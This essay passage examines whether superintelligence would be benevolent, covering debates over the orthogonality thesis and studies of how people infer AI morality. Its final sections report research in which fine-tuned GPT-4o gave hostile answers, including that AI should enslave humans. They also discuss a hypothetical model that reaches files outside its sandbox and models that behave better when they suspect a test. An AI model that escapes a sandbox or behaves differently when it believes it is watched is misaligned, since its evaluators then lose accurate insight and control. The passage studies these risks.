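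The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. If the Tall Order is true, that assumption is false.

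Dung defends the reply in a way that depends less on definitions. He argues that a machine may be very good at working out what it morally ought to do, but its present goals normally give it no reason to start caring about the answer. He concedes that humans do seem to change their final goals. But their deepest goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection rarely alters, or humans may differ from machines in this respect. In the most common training methods, developers specify a reward separately from the system's skill at obtaining it. Dung leaves open whether they could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities with any reward. If some abilities could develop only alongside certain goals, that would count against the orthogonality thesis.

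Müller and Cannon have therefore found a gap in an argument for pessimism, but this gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would be good. They acknowledge that powerful instrumental AI could do very significant damage and that the risk of extinction is still worth investigating.

### Education and moral improvement

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that anyone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". The practical version is about the minds that people are likely to meet or build, so it is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which is about the minds that are possible.

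Aaronson is more fairly read as reasoning from evidence than as committing the moralistic fallacy. He would commit the fallacy if he argued that the thesis must be false because it would be dreadful if education did not make people better. But he can be read as arguing that if the thesis were true, education would not improve people morally, that education does improve them, and that the thesis is therefore false. This argument is valid, and both premises are claims of fact. As evidence, Aaronson contends that the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly second-rate, with exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, while first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck despised the ideology. He also grants that a machine could master moral philosophy and never question its goal of making paperclips, and denies only that this is obvious.

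A few famous scientists are a selective sample, but the first premise is the larger problem. Most people already care somewhat about others, and education can improve their conduct by showing them who is suffering and what would help. That improvement requires no link between intelligence and final goals. A machine that cared about nobody could learn the same facts and use them for something else. Bostrom makes a related point when he describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds.

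### What engineers would never build

Pinker has argued that a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid". In a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he adds that no technologically sophisticated society "would ever invent and empower" such a machine. On its own, this sounds like an inference that a sensible society will not do something because it ought not to.

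Pinker supplies the missing cause in a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Over the twentieth century, people in rich countries came to value human life more, and governments and engineers responded with regulations and safer designs. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. He expects the same culture of safety to govern AI, so engineers will test a system before giving it control of anything important.

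This is a proper bridge premise, and the evidence for it is impressive. However, Pinker says engineers achieved these gains by using feedback from accident statistics, which means many people died while the engineers were learning. The method works when a society can survive its early mistakes. If humanity did not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence, there would be no statistics to learn from. Petersen warns that humanity's survival so far is no evidence that it tends to survive such risks, since nobody would be around to observe a failure. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer, "Don't build one," is sensible, but it does not show that people will follow it.

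Pinker agrees with Bostrom that goals are separate from intelligence. He calls them "extraneous to the intelligence" and uses this against people who assume that a smart machine would want to dominate. Bostrom's worry does not require such a desire, because a machine could seek resources just to make paperclips. Pinker also argues that interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence, so a smart machine would not flood a town when asked to maintain the water level behind a dam. The machine would understand the request, but whether it would act on what the speaker meant depends on its goals, which Pinker separates from intelligence.

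The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, concedes that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence but thinks it rational to proceed as if someone will find out. He compares this problem with two others. In early 2016 no electric car could travel 600 kilometres on one charge, but batteries were improving and engineers knew roughly how to continue. By contrast, no existing trend points towards fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, so it would be foolish to start building cages for one. Agar likens controlling AI to the battery problem because he expects progress in AI to provide the solution.

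The comparison is weaker than it looks, because battery engineers were already improving range, which was what they needed. AI research mainly improves what machines can do, and the ability to control them might not keep up. Agar also argues that machines will acquire agency, the ability to form plans and act on them in the world, only gradually. He points out that IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch but could not plan a trip there. Gradual change would give people time to notice problems, though they would still have to know how to fix them.

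The confidence Agar needs depends on the stakes. By the threshold given earlier, if wrongly relying on a solution is 999 times as bad as delaying AI needlessly, relying on one makes sense only when the chance of a solution exceeds 99.9%. Agar argues that people should not give up great benefits for fear of something very improbable, but this argument requires disaster to be very improbable, which the battery comparison cannot establish.

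### Other names for the charge

Critics have often called this kind of optimism anthropomorphism, the mistake of attributing human traits to things that lack them. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the women and never asked what an alien would find attractive. Someone who assumes that any intelligent mind would be drawn to goodness may be making the same mistake. Pinker makes a similar charge against the pessimists, who he thinks confuse human ambitions with the nature of intelligence.

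These arguments could also be called wishful thinking. Petersen warns that people can fall into it when they consider risks as large as extinction, though he defends a hopeful conclusion himself. This charge is closer to the moralistic fallacy, but it concerns a person's motives. The arguments may well fail. Waser's fails if cooperation stops being advantageous, Pearce's if understanding pain does not bring concern, and Petersen's if a machine can learn people's goals without sharing them. In none of these cases would the mistake be inferring an "is" from an "ought". That mistake appears only if one reads Aaronson's remark as a complaint about an unwelcome result, or Pinker's "would ever invent and empower" without his evidence about safety.

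## What experiments on people and on AI systems show

Writers who predict a benevolent superintelligence usually give reasons, but most people never write out such an argument, and their expectations may depend more directly on what they want to be true. Psychologists have studied how far moral judgement affects beliefs about facts and, more recently, what people expect of intelligent machines. Other researchers have tested the behaviour of capable AI models.

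### Moral judgement and belief about facts

A person who thinks capital punishment is wrong may find it awkward to admit that it deters murderers. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) argued that people often resolve such conflicts by adjusting their view of the facts. They first gave participants versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several others, and also asked about real controversies such as stem cell research. One sample consisted of 1,567 visitors to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's website, according to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*. The more participants thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it.

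That correlation could also arise if people object to executions because they think executions achieve nothing. In a third study, Liu and Ditto therefore had participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment is inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays did not discuss costs or benefits, yet participants' beliefs about them shifted in line with the essay they had read. This is close to a direct demonstration of the moralistic fallacy, because participants had learned nothing new about what executions do. The effects of capital punishment are hard to measure, though, and people's beliefs may shift less where the evidence is better.

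People in a hurry may treat immoral actions as impossible. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), the psychologists Phillips and Cushman asked online participants whether someone with a problem could solve it in various ways. Some solutions were ordinary, like taking a taxi, and others were immoral, irrational or physically impossible. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the rest had to wait and think first. Those who reflected rarely called the immoral or irrational solutions impossible, but those who rushed did so almost 40% of the time, according to *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a summary for TheScienceBreaker. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated the effect for immoral actions in a registered report, meaning that the journal approved the plan before the researchers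 collected the data.

Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that this is a practical way to make decisions, since people should not waste time on options they ought not to take. It suits someone planning their own day but not someone predicting what a burglar will do. The rushed participants may also have used "impossible" loosely, as a parent does when telling a child "you can't hit your sister". The effect mostly disappears when people stop to think, and people who argue about superintelligence have had years to think about the question.

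People sometimes approve of letting morality influence their beliefs, so reflection does not always remove that influence. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, gave 839 American adults one of six stories. In one, Adam hears that campus police found cocaine in the room of his childhood friend John, who lives alone and spends time with known dealers. John says he is innocent and asks Adam to trust him. Participants estimated the probability that an impartial AI with all of Adam's information would assign to John's innocence, and then said what Adam ought to believe.

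Across the six stories, participants put the impartial estimate at 31% on average and the belief the character ought to hold at 41%. More than half (53%) said the character should be more optimistic than the impartial estimate, and 17% prescribed a belief outside the range they had called consistent with the evidence. The gap was largest in the story about a newlywed who learns that 70% of similar marriages end in divorce. It disappeared in a story about guessing whether a woman was a surgeon or a nurse.

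Participants also thought the characters could read the evidence more favourably than the AI could. On average, they put the most optimistic estimate the evidence allowed at 54% for the character and 50% for the AI, although both had the same information. The drug inspector only demanded more evidence, but these participants allowed the character to change the estimate itself.

These answers show what people approve of. They do not show that people reason this way themselves, as Cusimano warned in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, therefore asked 347 people about their own beliefs, including whether God exists and whether people have free will. Participants usually followed the evidence as they saw it, believing 90% of the propositions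 it favoured and 17% of those it did not. That 17% share rose to 43% among the fifth of propositions they rated most morally beneficial. In some of these cases they thought the evidence was evenly balanced, so they were not always believing against it.

These people may not have committed the moralistic fallacy. Someone who says "my evidence doesn't favour free will, but believing in it makes me a better person" recognises that the benefit is not evidence. That is closer to Kant's practical faith. Liu and Ditto's third study is better evidence of the fallacy, because the moral argument changed what participants thought was true.

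### OmegaAI and Tom

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people who learn that a machine is intelligent also expect it to be good. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The first four were pilots. In one, the AI had shown its intelligence by helping to develop vaccines, which could itself make people think well of it, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

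The main studies used two designs. In the high-or-low design, each participant read about either a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Experts had supposedly found the agent's intelligence to be extremely high or very low, and participants rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous it would be. In the before-and-after design, participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough in machine learning, or a pill in Tom's case, had made it superhumanly intelligent. Other participants read about changes in morality and judged intelligence.

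In both designs, people expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. In the before-and-after version of Study 1, expected morality rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale for Tom and about 1.1 points for OmegaAI.

"Moral" can refer to moral competence, the ability to understand and predict moral judgements, or to moral motivation, which is caring about acting on them. It is reasonable to expect a smarter machine to have more moral competence, but according to the orthogonality thesis it need not have more moral motivation.

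Studies 2a and 2b asked about competence and motivation separately. Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal an agent has. The competence questions covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. The motivation questions covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

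In Study 2a, which used the high-or-low design, the agent's described intelligence had a partial eta squared of 0.50 for ratings of competence and 0.16 for ratings of motivation. Partial eta squared is the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors. Described intelligence therefore affected competence ratings much more than motivation ratings, but people still expected the smarter agent to care more.

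Study 2b used the before-and-after design. In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked participants directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, on a scale from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". The table gives their results as Cohen's *d*, the change in standard deviations. Because the two studies asked different questions, comparing OmegaAI with Tom within each study is safer than comparing results between studies.

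| Effect of greater intelligence (*d*) | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation, Study 2b | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| Trustworthiness, Study 2b | 1.05 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Danger, Study 2b | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| Moral motivation, Study 3 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness, Study 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger, Study 3 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Myers and Everett worry that people will underestimate the risks of advanced AI because they expect intelligence to bring good intentions. Their results on trust fit this worry well, but their results on danger do not consistently. In Study 3, people expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In Study 2b, people expected it to be slightly less dangerous, and in Studies 1a and 2a, its intelligence made no clear difference to how dangerous they expected it to be. Myers and Everett suggest that people think a smarter machine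 could do more harm but would be less inclined to. Consistent with this, participants in Study 3 who expected a larger gain in moral motivation expected a smaller increase in danger.

It is less clear why people make the inference. Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021), in *Socio‑cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, argue that people have no natural category for AI and so think of it as having something like a human mind. Participants might also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would take care to make it ethical. Myers and Everett think this less likely, because the stories attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone. The wording may also have encouraged the inference, because the high-or-low stories told participants little about the agent except its intelligence and asked them to judge it "given" that intelligence. Study 3 did let participants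 answer that a trait would stay the same, but on average they predicted a change.

The participants were mostly British, came from an online recruitment site, and judged imaginary agents. Someone who trusts OmegaAI in a story might be more careful with a real system that controls their bank account.

These studies also concern an inference other than the moralistic fallacy. Participants inferred that a machine was good because it was intelligent, and researchers did not ask them whether an intelligent machine *ought* to be good. At most, participants made a related error, and even that is uncertain because, as Myers and Everett point out, the orthogonality thesis allows intelligence and good conduct to go together in practice.

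### Disapproval of AI

The opposite mistake would be to conclude that AI does not work, or does no good, because using it is wrong. The 2026 working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* is related but does not appear to measure this mistake. Its four studies include an analysis of news headlines and surveys of representative samples of Americans. Between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents were insensitive to consequences, and according to an earlier abstract of the paper, they said their views would not change even if AI proved beneficial.

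A person who grants that an AI lawyer would win more cases but still thinks nobody should use one is keeping the moral question separate from the factual one. They aren't letting a moral objection determine what they believe AI can do.

The final study measured behaviour. Participants returned 75 and 573 days after earlier surveys for a task in which using AI could benefit them. A one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly they had moralized AI was associated with a 42% decrease in its use. Participants who moralized AI more may have avoided it because they thought it was useless, or because they thought using it was wrong even if it was useful. Separating these explanations would require asking participants how well they expected the AI to perform.

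The researchers also found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. In another early abstract, they suggest that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalizations about AI's impact. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call this general process "factualization", meaning constructing factual-sounding justifications for moral views. The evidence in the abstract is that a single underlying attitude best explains people's views of different uses of AI. But someone who simply thinks AI is unreliable would also object to its use in art, law and companionship, so this pattern cannot show whether the moral attitude or the practical belief came first.

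*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports better evidence of motivated reasoning, from two preregistered studies of German citizens. People's attitudes toward AI biased their reasoning about its use in municipal services, in self-driving cars and in predicting reoffending. But an attitude toward AI may have nothing to do with morality. The missing experiment would resemble Liu and Ditto's third study. Researchers would give people a purely moral argument against AI and test whether they then expect AI to make more mistakes.

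### How capable models behave

People who expect smarter models to give better moral answers may be right about many current systems. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave about fifty models dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. Among models with publicly available weights, the larger ones tended to answer more like humans. Myers and Everett cite this work and a 2026 paper by Takemoto as growing evidence that more capable models match human moral intuitions better.

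They attribute the match largely to safety training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce highly rated ones. If this explanation is correct, the public is roughly right about current models but for the wrong reason, and a company that cut its safety work could produce a more intelligent model that behaved worse.

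Myers and Everett did not test this explanation, and it is probably incomplete, because a larger model can learn more about what people approve of from ordinary text, before any safety training. But knowing what people approve of is moral competence. A model with that knowledge could give the approved answer about a driverless car and still act badly when it had something to gain.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed how much a model's conduct can depend on its training. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The examples did not discuss ethics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The trained model sometimes said that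 AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, training did not lead to harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

This counts against the idea that a capable model will keep behaving well whatever people train it to do. Its behaviour, good or bad, has to come from the training. But if the effects of narrow training in bad behaviour can spread so widely, there is some hope that the effects of training in good behaviour might spread too.

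When a new model behaves better than the one before it, the cause can be hard to identify. Suppose a developer tests two of its models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program inside set limits. The older model uses files from outside the sandbox in 40% of scenarios, and the newer, more capable one does so in 4%. The developer has probably changed the training as well, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of the new training. The developer could also test a less capable model that had received the new training. If that model also used outside files in about 4% of scenarios, training would be the likelier explanation.

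### When a model suspects a test

The newer model's low rate would be even harder to interpret if the model treated the scenario as a test. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in one that looks real.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of test scenarios, and its rate of out-of-bounds access is *a* in those scenarios and *b* in the rest. The measured rate is then *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. In ordinary use the model might have little reason to suspect a test, so its rate there would be closer to *b*.

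For example, suppose the newer model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and never goes out of bounds in those. To produce the measured rate of 4%, it must go out of bounds in 40% of the remaining scenarios, since 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If suspicion made no difference, its rate in those remaining scenarios would be 4%. Both cases give the same overall rate. A model that suspects a test could even behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in the test is real and so no harm can follow. Researchers can look at the scenarios in which a model voices no suspicion, but it may suspect a test without saying so.

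Even a perfect measurement of *b* would describe only the model that researchers tested. Developers can correct current models partly because people can recognise many of their bad answers. A superintelligence might produce plans that no human could evaluate, and nobody knows whether training that worked on weaker models would still work on it. If a current model often goes out of bounds, that does not show that a superintelligence would be hostile, because the model might take a file from outside its sandbox simply to finish its task.
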